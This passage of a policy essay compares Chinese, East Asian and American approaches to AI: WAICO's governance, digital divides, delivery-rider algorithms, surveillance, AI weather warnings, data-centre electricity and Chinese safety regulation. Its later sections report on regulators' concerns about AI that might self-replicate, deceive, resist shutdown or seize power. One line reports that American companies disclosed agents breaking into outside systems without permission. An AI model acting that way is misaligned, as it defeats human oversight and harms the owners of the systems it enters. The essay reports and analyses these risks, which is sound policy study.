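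The agreement's rules look equal on paper. Anna Sytnik, a Russian specialist who advises on BRICS, examined them in the Kommersant newspaper article *Интеллектуальное большинство*. Each member has one vote on the council, which seeks consensus but can otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 members voted, 26 could pass a measure and 13 could block it, so China has no veto. The agreement covers only civilian uses of AI.

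Sytnik points out that equal votes do not give members an equal part in preparing decisions. The secretariat will be in Shanghai, and the agreement does not provide for a permanent, independent scientific body to check its technical proposals. WAICO may accept money from governments, companies and individuals on top of annual fees, but the agreement does not limit one donor's share or require a public register of gifts. A country that pays most of the staff and writes most of the drafts can get the decisions it wants without winning many votes.

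Members also have their own reasons for joining the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, hoped membership would help sell Russian AI abroad, according to Interfax's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в сфере ИИ* (2026). Kazakhstan joined the American group Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. Sytnik reports that the US government has drafted a warning that countries in both could lose their place in Pax Silica. India, which wants to speak for the Global South itself, has stayed out of WAICO.

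Most of the work in WAICO's first months was setting it up. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, and three days later a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was still working to make the organisation operational, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of Russia's decree, so one of the dates may be wrong.

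WAICO members held a first meeting in Beijing. Iran proposed a department for AI ethics and asked for affordable access to computing power and models for every country, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Such proposals show what members want from WAICO, but nobody can yet judge it by how many officials it has trained or how much computing time it has supplied. Meanwhile, China has kept recruiting members, and its ambassador in Washington even invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*.

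### Rural schools and people without smartphones

Chinese officials usually describe inequality within the country as a gap between regions or between cities and the countryside. At the end of 2023, 83.3% of urban residents and 66.5% of rural residents used the internet, according to the China Internet Network Information Center. The plan to put diagnostic software in village clinics is part of the effort to narrow these gaps.

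From 2004 the Chinese government used satellites to send recorded lessons by the country's best teachers to more than 100 million rural pupils. Nicola Bianchi, Yi Lu and Hong Song (2022), in *The Effect of Computer-Assisted Learning on Students' Long-Term Development*, found that pupils who had the lessons did better at school and later at work, with effects lasting up to ten years. This is unusually good evidence that technology can narrow a gap between city and village, although the programme did not use AI.

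Software that sets exercises has a weaker record than it first seemed to. In an experiment at 43 Beijing schools for the children of migrant workers, Fang Lai and colleagues (2015) found that two computer sessions a week raised maths scores by 0.15 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. But such sessions also give children extra time to study. Yue Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Isolating the "Tech" from EdTech*, therefore gave some rural classes computer sessions and others similar sessions with paper workbooks. The programme as a whole helped, but the computers had little or no benefit beyond that of the workbooks. A modern AI tutor may do better because it can explain mistakes in a way that this software couldn't. A ministry could find out by comparing it with an extra hour of ordinary teaching.

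Digital services can also exclude people. In November 2020, relatives had to lift a 94-year-old woman in Hubei province up to a bank machine so that it could scan her face, and a video caused an outcry. That month, the State Council told agencies to keep staffed counters, accept cash and help older people with their phones. Services that move to AI raise the same problem. A clinic that books appointments by chatbot, for example, still needs someone to answer the telephone for patients who can't use the chatbot.

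South Korea measures its digital divide each year. In the science ministry's survey for 2023, older people's overall digital level was 70.7% of the general population's. Across all the disadvantaged groups surveyed, access to devices and the internet was above 95% of the general level, but skills were only about 65%, so providing more devices would leave most of the gap in place. The government has run local training centres since 2020, and a Digital Inclusion Act took effect in January 2026.

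Korea has also seen one equity project fail. The education ministry introduced AI textbooks in 2025, partly to give every child the individual help that richer families buy from private tutors. Teachers and parents objected to the cost, the rushed rollout and the screen time, and within six months the National Assembly had revoked the books' status as official textbooks. Schools may still use them, but those with more money and more enthusiastic teachers are the most likely to do so, which works against the original aim.

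Japan has concentrated on older people and schoolchildren. Since 2021 the government has funded free smartphone lessons for older people at phone shops and community centres. By 2021 it had also given nearly every pupil of compulsory school age a computer or tablet. Attendance figures for the smartphone lessons, like the adoption rates in China's AI Plus, don't measure whether people can later do practical tasks on their own, such as booking a doctor's appointment.

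### Delivery riders and their algorithms

Chinese regulators have gone further on food-delivery deadlines, which American campaigners would also recognise as a matter of equity. In 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps estimated how long a trip should take and fined riders who were late. Riders ran red lights to avoid the fines. This was sensible for each rider, but the software used their faster trips as new data and shortened the deadlines, which made the job more dangerous.

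In 2021, Chinese regulators told delivery platforms to set more moderate targets instead of using the "strictest algorithm" as their standard. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require companies that schedule work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. Meituan, the largest delivery platform, later said it would end fines for lateness by the end of 2025. Comparing riders' injuries before and after these changes would be the best test of whether they worked, but independent figures are scarce.

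A similar California law for warehouses, in force since 2022, requires large employers to tell workers their quotas and bans quotas that leave no time for breaks or using the toilet. The two places differ more in how freely workers can organise. American workers can form independent unions, although many employers resist them. In China the only legal unions belong to a federation under the Communist Party, and riders may well get a better algorithm, but only if officials decide they should. In 2021 Chinese police detained Chen Guojiang, who had organised thousands of riders through online chat groups.

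### Dependence on Chinese technology

Critics of China's capacity-building expect it to make poorer countries dependent on Chinese suppliers. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer calls the popularity of Chinese open-source models a rare chance to "cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack" (the chips, cloud services and models that run together). She sees WAICO as a way to steer the Global South towards that stack.

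Such dependence would build up gradually. A health ministry might send staff to a seminar in Shanghai, where they learn on Chinese tools, and then buy a records system from the company that supplies those tools. Its hospitals might store ten years of scans in that system's format. If the supplier then raised its prices, switching to another would mean retraining the staff and converting the records. Sytnik adds that China writes its own technical standards into contracts and aid programmes, which makes a rival's equipment harder to add later.

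Supporters can reply that an open model creates less dependence than a closed one. A ministry that has downloaded a model can run it on its own servers, and the developer can't switch off that copy or raise its price. But the ministry still needs someone to supply chips and the next version. American technology carries a similar risk, because the US government has shown through its export controls that it will cut off buyers for political reasons. A government worried about either supplier would do best to insist on open formats and use both, which is roughly what Kazakhstan is trying to do.

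In *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, Ng and Chan (2026) note that developing countries often find Chinese open models cheaper than American models, which are largely closed. Schaefer thinks that governments "priced out of frontier US models" may find the Chinese offer attractive, but she wants to see a broader range of members before calling WAICO a success.

American companies and the US government also offer help. In September 2024, Google announced a $120 million fund for AI education and training around the world. That same month, the State Department and eight companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised more than $100 million for AI in developing countries. Meta has let people download its Llama models since 2023, and OpenAI released two open models in 2025. The money promised may well exceed the cost of China's 5,000 training places, which China hasn't published. However,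 these programmes don't give poorer countries a vote on anything, and a company can end its programme whenever its priorities change.

Some people in the region find both offers too narrow. Elina Noor, a Malaysian analyst, argues in the Centre on Asia and Globalisation's *Counterpoint Southeast Asia #10* (2024) that rivalry between great powers distracts Southeast Asian governments from the labour and resources that AI consumes. She describes workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines who review hundreds of items a day, some showing murder or sexual violence, and who often receive little counselling. Fairer access to models would not raise these workers' pay. Noor also welcomes language models built for the region, including one from Alibaba that handles eight regional languages and one from Singapore trained on eleven.

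### Equal states and unequal citizens

China's treatment of minorities is a more serious objection to its claims about equity. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a police app used in Xinjiang, the home of the mostly Muslim Uyghurs. The app was part of a system that collected personal data on residents and flagged people for investigation if, for example, they used too much electricity or avoided their neighbours. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims there may amount to crimes against humanity. The Chinese government rejects the findings and describes its policies as counter-terrorism and job training.

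Chinese diplomats can hold their position consistently because they are claiming equality for states. WAICO sets no conditions on members' political systems, so poor democracies and dictatorships can join on the same terms. The same principle protects members from questions about how they use AI on their own people. Myanmar, whose army drove out most of the Rohingya minority in 2017 and seized power in 2021, was among the first to sign.

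*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy facial-recognition technology from China, especially in years of unrest. It found no such pattern in AI bought from the United States. These purchases show that a country's access to AI can mean access to surveillance technology for its police. The data can't show that the technology made those governments more repressive, since a government already planning a crackdown may buy it in preparation.

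American police misuse the technology too. In 2020 Detroit officers arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family after a program wrongly matched his face to a shoplifter's. He sued, and in 2024 the city agreed to stop making arrests based on a face match alone. A Uyghur whom the Xinjiang system flagged by mistake had no comparable way to find out why or to change the rule.

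## The environment: AI as a tool and as a user of power

People use AI to forecast storms, balance power grids and find polluters, but the data centres that train and run it consume a lot of electricity and water. A government can use AI well for environmental work and still power it badly, for example by giving poorer countries good storm warnings while running its data centres on coal.

### Weather warnings and MAZU

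Conventional forecasters use supercomputers to calculate, from the laws of physics, how the atmosphere will change over the next few days. An AI weather model instead learns from decades of records how the atmosphere tends to change. Training takes a lot of computing, but the trained model can produce a forecast in minutes on modest hardware, which appeals to countries that can't afford a supercomputer.

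Published tests support AI weather forecasting. In *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks* (2023), Kaifeng Bi and colleagues at the Chinese company Huawei used their model to track 88 tropical cyclones from 2018. Three days ahead, it placed the storms an average of 120 km from their true positions, compared with 162 km for Europe's leading conventional forecast. However, it tended to underestimate the storms' strength, which coastal towns need to know as well as the path. Google DeepMind published similarly good results that year for its own model, GraphCast, so both sides have had success with this use of AI.

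China's main environmental offer to other countries is the MAZU warning system, named after a sea goddess. The China Meteorological Administration launched it in July 2025, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China shares multi-hazard early warning system globally* (2025). According to Global Times' *At MAZU's 'birthplace'*, the system takes in images from China's Fengyun satellites and readings from weather stations, and displays forecasts from Chinese, European, American, Japanese and German institutions side by side. Forecasters can see where these disagree and estimate how the weather will affect crops, fishing boats or buildings. ECNS's *China's AI weather agent being deployed globally* (2026) describes a version for cities that also sends alerts and maps routes to emergency shelters.

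*Can AI Help the World Prepare for Extreme Weather?* (Liu, 2026) describes how forecasters in Papua New Guinea used the platform as Cyclone Maila approached in April 2026. They followed the storm on satellite images, then projected its path, winds and rainfall with a conventional Chinese model and an AI model called Fengqing.

More than 40 national weather agencies use MAZU over the internet. A version adapted to local needs runs in Pakistan, Ethiopia, the Solomon Islands, Jordan, Sri Lanka, Mongolia and Djibouti. Jordan's version sends warnings in Arabic, according to ARY News' *China to extend AI-powered meteorological early warning system to 30 countries* (2026). Pakistani forecasters found the connection to China too slow, so engineers from both countries installed a server in Islamabad. City News Service's *China Unveils AI System to Sharpen Global Weather Warnings* reports that an upgrade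 for Djibouti, due in service by the end of 2026, will divide the map into squares 3 km wide instead of 9 km. Smaller squares can allow separate forecasts for a port and the hills behind it, though those forecasts may still be wrong.

Chinese officials and some foreign users credit MAZU with earlier warnings and smaller losses, but they cite no independent study. The savings that Fujian Provincial Government (2026) publicised, for example, come from port statistics. A proper test would compare MAZU's warnings with those of the older system for the same storms, counting both false alarms and missed storms. It would also check whether people received the warnings and could act on them.

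Xi's pledge to give 30 countries access to MAZU is hard to assess because it is unclear what counts as access. If access over the internet counts, more than 30 countries had it before he spoke. If only adapted systems count, China must add 23 to the existing seven, which would be a substantial aid programme.

### Balancing grids and finding polluters

A power grid must produce almost exactly as much electricity as people use at every moment, which becomes harder as wind and solar power grow. Suppose an operator expects 1,000 megawatts (MW) of wind power tomorrow but knows the forecast could be 200 MW too high, so it keeps 200 MW of gas plants ready. If an AI model halves the possible error, the operator needs only 100 MW in reserve and burns less gas.

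In 2019 Google's DeepMind reported that predicting the output of 700 MW of American wind farms 36 hours ahead had raised the value of their electricity by about 20%. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show how much carbon the forecasts saved. Grid operators elsewhere often lack the data to copy the method. Policies that open up electricity data cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

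Software can also combine satellite images, sensor readings and wind direction to estimate where a cloud of pollution began, so that officials can send an inspector there. From 2017 China's environment ministry divided the region around Beijing into squares 3 km wide and sent inspectors to the most polluted ones. In the West, Climate TRACE, a coalition that former US vice-president Al Gore helped to found, uses AI and satellite images to estimate emissions from individual power plants and factories.

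The most convincing evidence from China concerns automatic pollution sensors, a simpler technology than AI. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone et al., 2022) examines what happened when the central government used them to replace monitoring by local officials. Reported levels of PM10, a common kind of particle pollution, immediately rose by 35%, which suggests that officials had been hiding pollution to protect their careers. An AI model trained on the old figures would have learned to underestimate pollution too.

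### How much electricity, and from what

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 415 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of global electricity use. Their use rose to 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In November 2026 the agency projected that use would reach 1,000 TWh by 2030, with data centres designed for AI accounting for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports. These totals also include work other than AI, such as storing photographs and processing payments.

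| | Data-centre electricity, 2024 | Share of world total | Main source expected by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 187 TWh | 45% | Gas, about 60% |
| China | about 104 TWh | 25% | Coal, about half (AI data centres) |
| Europe | about 62 TWh | 15% | Renewables, about 70% (EU only) |

The last column comes from the IEA's forecasts in TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. The rest of China's supply would be mostly renewable, with some nuclear power. Coal emits roughly twice as much carbon dioxide as gas per unit of electricity, so a Chinese data centre could easily account for as much carbon as an American one of the same size, even with more renewable power.

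In April 2025 the IEA expected data centres' emissions to grow from 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to 300 million by 2035, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The agency now expects a 70% rise by 2030. If that rise starts from about 180 million tonnes, emissions would reach the earlier forecast about five years early. The total would still be less than 1% of global emissions, so the strongest complaints about data centres tend to come from people who share a grid, a river or a road with one.

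### Efficiency rules and crowded grids in East Asia

Engineers measure a data centre's overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is its total power divided by the power that goes to computing. Suppose the servers draw 40 MW, while cooling, lighting and electrical losses take another 20 MW. The PUE is 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. If better cooling reduces the overhead to 8 MW, the total falls to 48 MW and the PUE to 1.2. Over a year that saves about 105 million kilowatt-hours.

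A data centre with a low power usage effectiveness (PUE) can still use a lot of electricity. If the owner of a data centre that draws 48 MW at a PUE of 1.2 doubles the number of servers, it will draw 96 MW at the same PUE. The ratio also leaves out where the electricity comes from, so a data centre with a PUE of 1.2 that runs on coal emits far more carbon than one with a PUE of 1.5 that runs on hydropower.

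In 2024 China's central government called for data centres nationwide to reach an average PUE below 1.5 by the end of 2025, with a limit of 1.25 for new large ones. New projects in the national computing hubs were to stay within 1.2 and get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. Several of these hubs are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, under a programme called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" that began in 2022. Land is cheaper there, much of the region is cooler, and wind, solar or hydropower supplies more electricity than local people need.

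The western hubs suit work that can wait, such as training a model or storing records. An application that must answer a user in Shanghai almost instantly works better on servers nearby. The environmental gain also depends on the hour, because Inner Mongolia and Ningxia have many coal plants that can supply a data centre when the wind drops. An operator can buy certificates for renewable electricity to cover those hours, but the certificates don't change which plants were running.

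Japan and South Korea have less room to move data centres to regions with spare power. Japan's are concentrated around Tokyo and Osaka, and a new one in a popular district such as Inzai can wait years for a grid connection. The government wants more of them in Hokkaido and Kyushu, which have more spare renewable power. But the eastern and western grids run at different frequencies, which limits how much electricity they can share. Japan also has an efficiency benchmark, a PUE of 1.4 by 2030, but demand is harder to manage. Data centres are likely to account for more than half of the growth in Japan's electricity use over five years, according to the IEA's *AI is set to drive surging electricity demand from data centres*.

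About 60% of South Korea's data centres are in and around Seoul, while many large power plants are on distant coasts. Since 2024 the government has required large new users to show how they would affect the grid, partly to push them out of the capital region. Residents along the routes have delayed some of the power lines that could bring Seoul more electricity. In 2024, two years before the Texas pause, Taiwan's state-owned power company went further and stopped approving supply for data centres above 5 MW in the north of the island.

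These governments' main concern about electricity is that they may run out of it. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan import nearly all their fuel, so a war in the Middle East can threaten their data centres as well as their homes. Fatih Birol, the IEA's head, has noticed growing unease in Asia about relying on foreign gas, according to *AI基建激增電網吃緊 IEA預期四年後碳排增七成*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The agency thinks importing countries may turn to domestic coal, nuclear power and renewables. All three would make supply more secure, but coal would raise emissions while the other two would reduce them.

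### American voters against data centres

Texas had tried to attract data centres for a decade. In 2015 its governor, Greg Abbott, signed a law exempting large ones from sales tax for 20 years. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that by August 2026 companies had asked to connect projects to the grid that would draw 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, with data centres accounting for about 90% of this. Many of these projects will never be built, partly because developers often apply in several places before choosing one. But the state knew little about the rest. Regulators had asked 377 data-centre firms about power and water, and only 28 replied, according to Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects*.

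On 3 August Abbott told regulators to stop approving grid connections until they had audited every project's power, water, finances and effects on neighbours. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that data centres that generated all their own power could still go ahead. This gave developers in a hurry a reason to install gas turbines, so an order meant to protect the grid could make local air pollution worse.

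Abbott stopped environmental permits for data centres in September, then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a full moratorium. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the state had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, before the grid operator published the audit's findings. One of the first permits went to a gas plant for a SpaceX data centre.

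Opposition to data centres extended beyond Texas. New York had imposed a statewide moratorium on the largest new ones in July. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that 46 of the 47 local ballot measures decided across the country by 4 November ended in favour of tighter control. San Francisco and Oakland also paused approvals that autumn, according to La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers*, so some of the opposition comes from the AI companies' own region.

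Not all of this opposition is environmentalism. Many opponents worry about their bills, their water or the noise, and some would object just as strongly to a warehouse. The worry about bills has some support. Cornell researchers who studied four American power grids found that the added costs fell hardest on poorer, rural households, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*. But water shortages and exhaust from gas turbines are environmental harms, and American voters have made politicians respond to them.

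East Asians object to data centres too. In Goyang, near Seoul, residents fought one planned close to their apartment blocks. People in China can't vote on a data centre, so a lack of visible protest is poor evidence that they don't mind. China's central government has national efficiency limits that Washington lacks, and it promotes environmental uses of AI abroad more actively. However, in his Shanghai speech, Xi offered poorer countries storm warnings without mentioning AI's electricity use. The claim that the environment is an "Eastern" priority is therefore too broad, though it has some truth as a comparison between Beijing's plans and Silicon Valley companies' race to build.

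### How the companies answer

The industry has mostly avoided a direct fight with voters. After Abbott's order, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, hoped the audit would distinguish responsible users of water and energy from the others, according to International Business Times UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that has received money from Meta, appeals instead to the national interest, comparing data centres to railways and highways. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to keep its costs off other customers' bills. If regulators enforce this promise, it would address one of the main complaints, but it would not reduce Microsoft's power use.

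The companies also buy more renewable power than any other corporate customers. By 2026 data-centre operators had signed conditional deals for 45 gigawatts from small nuclear reactors, up from 25 at the end of 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Those reactors will take years to build, if they are built at all, and developers are planning gas plants in the meantime. About 180 gigawatts of proposed gas power in the United States was linked to data centres in August 2026, although many of the projects designed to supply a single site were at an early stage. Microsoft promised in 2020 to remove more carbon than it emits by 2030, but four years later its emissions were about 23% higher.

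Companies can be less conciliatory in practice when a town objects. In Aurora, Colorado, Vantage Data Centers abandoned a 500 MW project in November after months of protest. Microsoft applied to build another data centre there hours before the city's moratorium took effect, as OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* reports.

Some people in the industry argue that AI will save more carbon than it emits. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said in 2024 that he would rather bet on AI solving the climate problem than constrain AI. The IEA's 2025 report partly supports him, estimating that existing uses of AI, if widely adopted, could cut energy-related emissions by about 5% in 2035, several times what data centres were expected to emit. Most of those savings depend on factories, grid operators and building owners changing how they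 work, so a company can't count on them to offset this year's emissions from gas turbines. The agency has since found that AI's energy use is growing faster than these applications are spreading.

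## How East Asian governments treat risk, from content to loss of control

China's binding AI rules apply mainly when a product reaches the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover text, images, audio and video that a company offers to people in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies, universities and research institutes that build or use such systems without offering them to the public. A laboratory can therefore train a very capable model and use it in its own research without registering it. Some of the dangers that most worry people in San Francisco, such as a model escaping during testing, could arise at that stage.

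### What a provider must do before release

A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China checks its training data, tests the model's answers and sends the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Officials also test the model themselves before registering it. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services. A company that builds an app on a registered model goes through a lighter local procedure.

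The tests follow a technical standard that a national committee issued in February 2024 and later turned into a full national standard. The China Media Project studied the standard's 31 risks, which fall into five groups. Eight concern "core socialist values"; nine concern discrimination by ethnicity, sex, age or health; five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement; seven concern personal rights such as privacy; and two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields. The list has slightly more discrimination risks than political ones, but officials may not test the two equally hard.

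The tester draws at least 1,000 questions at random from the company's question bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a third sample, which contains questions it should answer, including some about China's history and political system. Without this last test, a developer could pass with a chatbot that avoided every sensitive subject.

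A 90% pass mark suits harms that are frequent and fairly small. Suppose a bank of 2,000 questions contains 20 about one risk. A random sample of 1,000 would include about ten of them, and a model that failed all ten would lose only one percentage point. A regulator might accept that for answers that damage someone's reputation. The same pass mark would be a poor test of whether a model can help make a pathogen more contagious, because one useful answer might be enough to cause serious harm.

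The 2024 standard does mention such dangers. Under its general provisions, developers should be careful with AI that could deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and should watch for the use of AI in malware or biological and chemical weapons. But none of the 31 risks specifically covers these dangers, so a company can build a complete question bank without testing for them.

Since September 2025 providers have also had to label AI-generated content. They must add a visible or audible notice to material that could mislead, and embed hidden data in the file that identifies the provider. Social media platforms check for this data and warn users if a post is, or may be, AI-generated. These rules address fraud and fake news, which were already common, and they apply to harmless cartoons as well as forged speeches.

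### Chatbots that act like people

The most detailed new rules cover AI companions. On 15 July 2026, China began to regulate services that imitate a person's character and way of talking to maintain an emotional relationship with the user. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that customer service, work assistants and teaching tools are exempt if they do not involve continuing emotional interaction.

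The provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial internet regulator before launch. It must do so again after a major technical change, and on reaching a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active ones. App stores have to check the assessment before they list the app. Article 23, in a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026), names what the provider should concentrate on:

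- security measures and the handling of training data
- how the service recognises and helps users in crisis
- how many users it has, how old they are and how long they spend on it
- protection for children and older people
- complaints, and the correction of any serious safety problem already found

Neither weapons nor loss of control is on that list, although a final clause covers anything else that deserves attention.

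The rules go into much more detail about everyday use. A provider may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, and it needs a parent's consent to offer other humanlike services to a child under 14. It must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and let them leave when they ask. If someone shows clear signs of planning suicide, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The rules also forbid flattering users until they become emotionally dependent. But the list of forbidden content begins with material that endangers national security or undermines the socialist system, so the same inspection can be used both to protect vulnerable users and to censor political content.

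The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), for violations that endanger someone's life or health and cause actual harm. For a service with a million users, that is 0.2 yuan per user. Regulators can also shut the service down, which is a far stronger threat.

Article 6 encourages companies to offer companionship to older people, which fits the government's plans for elder care. Article 10 forbids companies, but not local governments, from aiming to replace human contact.

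Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the rules use too narrow a standard to identify vulnerable people. They want regulators to consider mental state and to require risk testing in advance. Under the present rules, a severely depressed 35-year-old can expect help in an emergency, but not the extra protections that a child or an 80-year-old receives.

Concern about emotional dependence on chatbots extends beyond East Asia. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. China's restrictions are broader.

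In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, the Chinese lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) describe the companion rules as part of a burst of regulatory activity that spring. Within a few weeks, ministries also issued measures on ethics review and standards for humanoid robots, and the CAC published draft rules on digital humans. The ethics measures probably have the best chance of covering unreleased models, because they apply to AI activities that may pose ethical risks, not only to public services. Organisations must set up ethics committees, and outside experts must review certain projects that could strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. However, the committee members may work for the organisation whose project they judge.

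### Two versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese regulators discuss catastrophe most directly in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of risks and recommended responses that the same standards committee drew up under the CAC's guidance.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2024) | Version 2.0 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize power from people | Adds the possibility of a sudden jump in capability, and makes preventing loss of control a guiding principle |
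| Dangerous weapons | AI could help non-experts design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | Adds missiles, and warns that extremists could get weapons knowledge from models connected to outside sources |
| Response | Mostly general advice on testing, monitoring and emergency controls | More detail on human intervention and emergency shutdown, with five levels of risk |
| Legal force | None | None |

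Version 2.0 also links loss of control to human survival, in terms similar to those used in San Francisco. This is good evidence that officials and their technical advisers know the argument and consider it respectable enough to publish. It is much weaker evidence about what companies do, because the framework is not legally binding.

Voluntary documents in China can become binding in practice. The committee's 2024 testing standard started as a technical document, but companies followed it because officials used it to judge their applications. A test for loss of control could become binding in the same way if the committee wrote one and the CAC began asking for the results. Such a test would be hard to design well, because there is no agreed way to show that a model would never resist shutdown, whereas a chatbot's answer about Taiwan is easy to compare with the official line. *人工智能安全治理研究报告*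 (China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, 2026) describes defences for AI safety as still exploratory and the systems as increasingly hard to evaluate.

### What Xi meant by "loss of control"

In his Shanghai speech of July 2026, Xi asked governments for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI would always remain under human control. He also called for constant improvements in measures "to forestall loss of control". Nine days earlier he had told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes his tone as shifting from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

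Specialists in DigiChina's forum on the Shanghai speech disagreed about its significance. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS called it Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI specifically, since his warning in January had been about future technologies in general. She doubted that China's leaders had adopted the concerns of the international safety community, because "control" in Chinese policy can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In an essay published the day before the speech in the party's leading theory journal, "control" also seemed to include preserving human judgement and power.

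Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, saw a small but meaningful change. She thought Chinese decision-makers had treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern while those models lagged behind American ones. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, in her view, a government that wants to lead internationally has to address risks that other countries care about. She left open whether the shift was strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer expected practical consequences soon, including more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish.

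Arcesati and Lu both highlighted Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks". Arcesati thought it might indicate worry about flaws in the design of models. But version 2.0 of the framework had already used the same two Chinese terms, and it lists loss of control as a secondary risk, along with job losses and emotional dependence. Xi may have been endorsing his regulators' classification. That would still matter, because officials pay more attention to a technical document once the leader has repeated its language, but it wouldn't show that he expects machines to turn against people.

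Checking Schaefer's prediction is the best way to settle the argument. If the CAC starts to require tests of whether models can copy themselves or help with weapons, Xi's words will have changed what companies must do. Arcesati's caution will look justified if the CAC only adds questions about politics.

### The state security minister's six dangers

Chen Yixin's essay of September 2026, in a magazine run by the CAC, gives a fuller account of what Beijing fears. The Chinese text of his list, republished by the finance portal JRJ, has this order:

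1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumours and threaten the political system.
2. AI finds software flaws and builds attacks on critical infrastructure quickly and cheaply.
3. Foreign spies collect secrets with AI, and Chinese users leak data by typing it into foreign products.
4. Countries with a lead in AI restrict others' access to technology in the name of national security.
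5. Biased algorithms, misuse of personal data and unclear responsibility for automated decisions strain society faster than laws can adapt.
6. AI changes warfare by speeding up intelligence work, decisions and the choice of targets.

Chen's list of six dangers does not include loss of control. The fourth is a complaint about American export controls rather than a harm done by AI. Bias and privacy come fifth, which also counts against Hershock's picture of an East Asia that thinks first about care and fairness. Earlier in the essay (translated by Cowhig, 2026), Chen calls a better life for the people the ultimate goal of innovation and mentions education and health care, but he presents these as reasons to develop AI. His list of dangers is mainly about threats to the state.

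Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, thinks the essay shows that Beijing sees AI safety as a contest with adversaries rather than a shared humanitarian task. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* relays his view from the *New York Times*. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. However, the essay's author is a minister responsible for catching spies, so he would naturally write about them, and a health minister would probably have listed different risks.

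The second danger overlaps most with fears in San Francisco. Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that cyberattack has entered a new stage, in which AI systems find flaws in bulk and fight one another automatically. But Chen fears that a foreign state or organisation will use such a model successfully. American companies had already disclosed by then that some of their agents had broken into outside systems without permission. Someone mainly worried about loss of control would treat those intrusions as warnings about China's own models too, but Chen treats American models as weapons that others could use.

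Chen comes closest to the problem of unreliable agents when he discusses "lobsters", open-source tools that can operate a person's computer and became popular in China in early 2026. He warns that outsiders could take over the tools' permissions remotely, so the danger he describes still comes from a human intruder. At the Shanghai conference in July, officials and academics had discussed a wider range of questions about agents, according to Samm Sacks in the DigiChina forum, including who is liable for their actions and whether humanoid robots should carry lifelong identity numbers.

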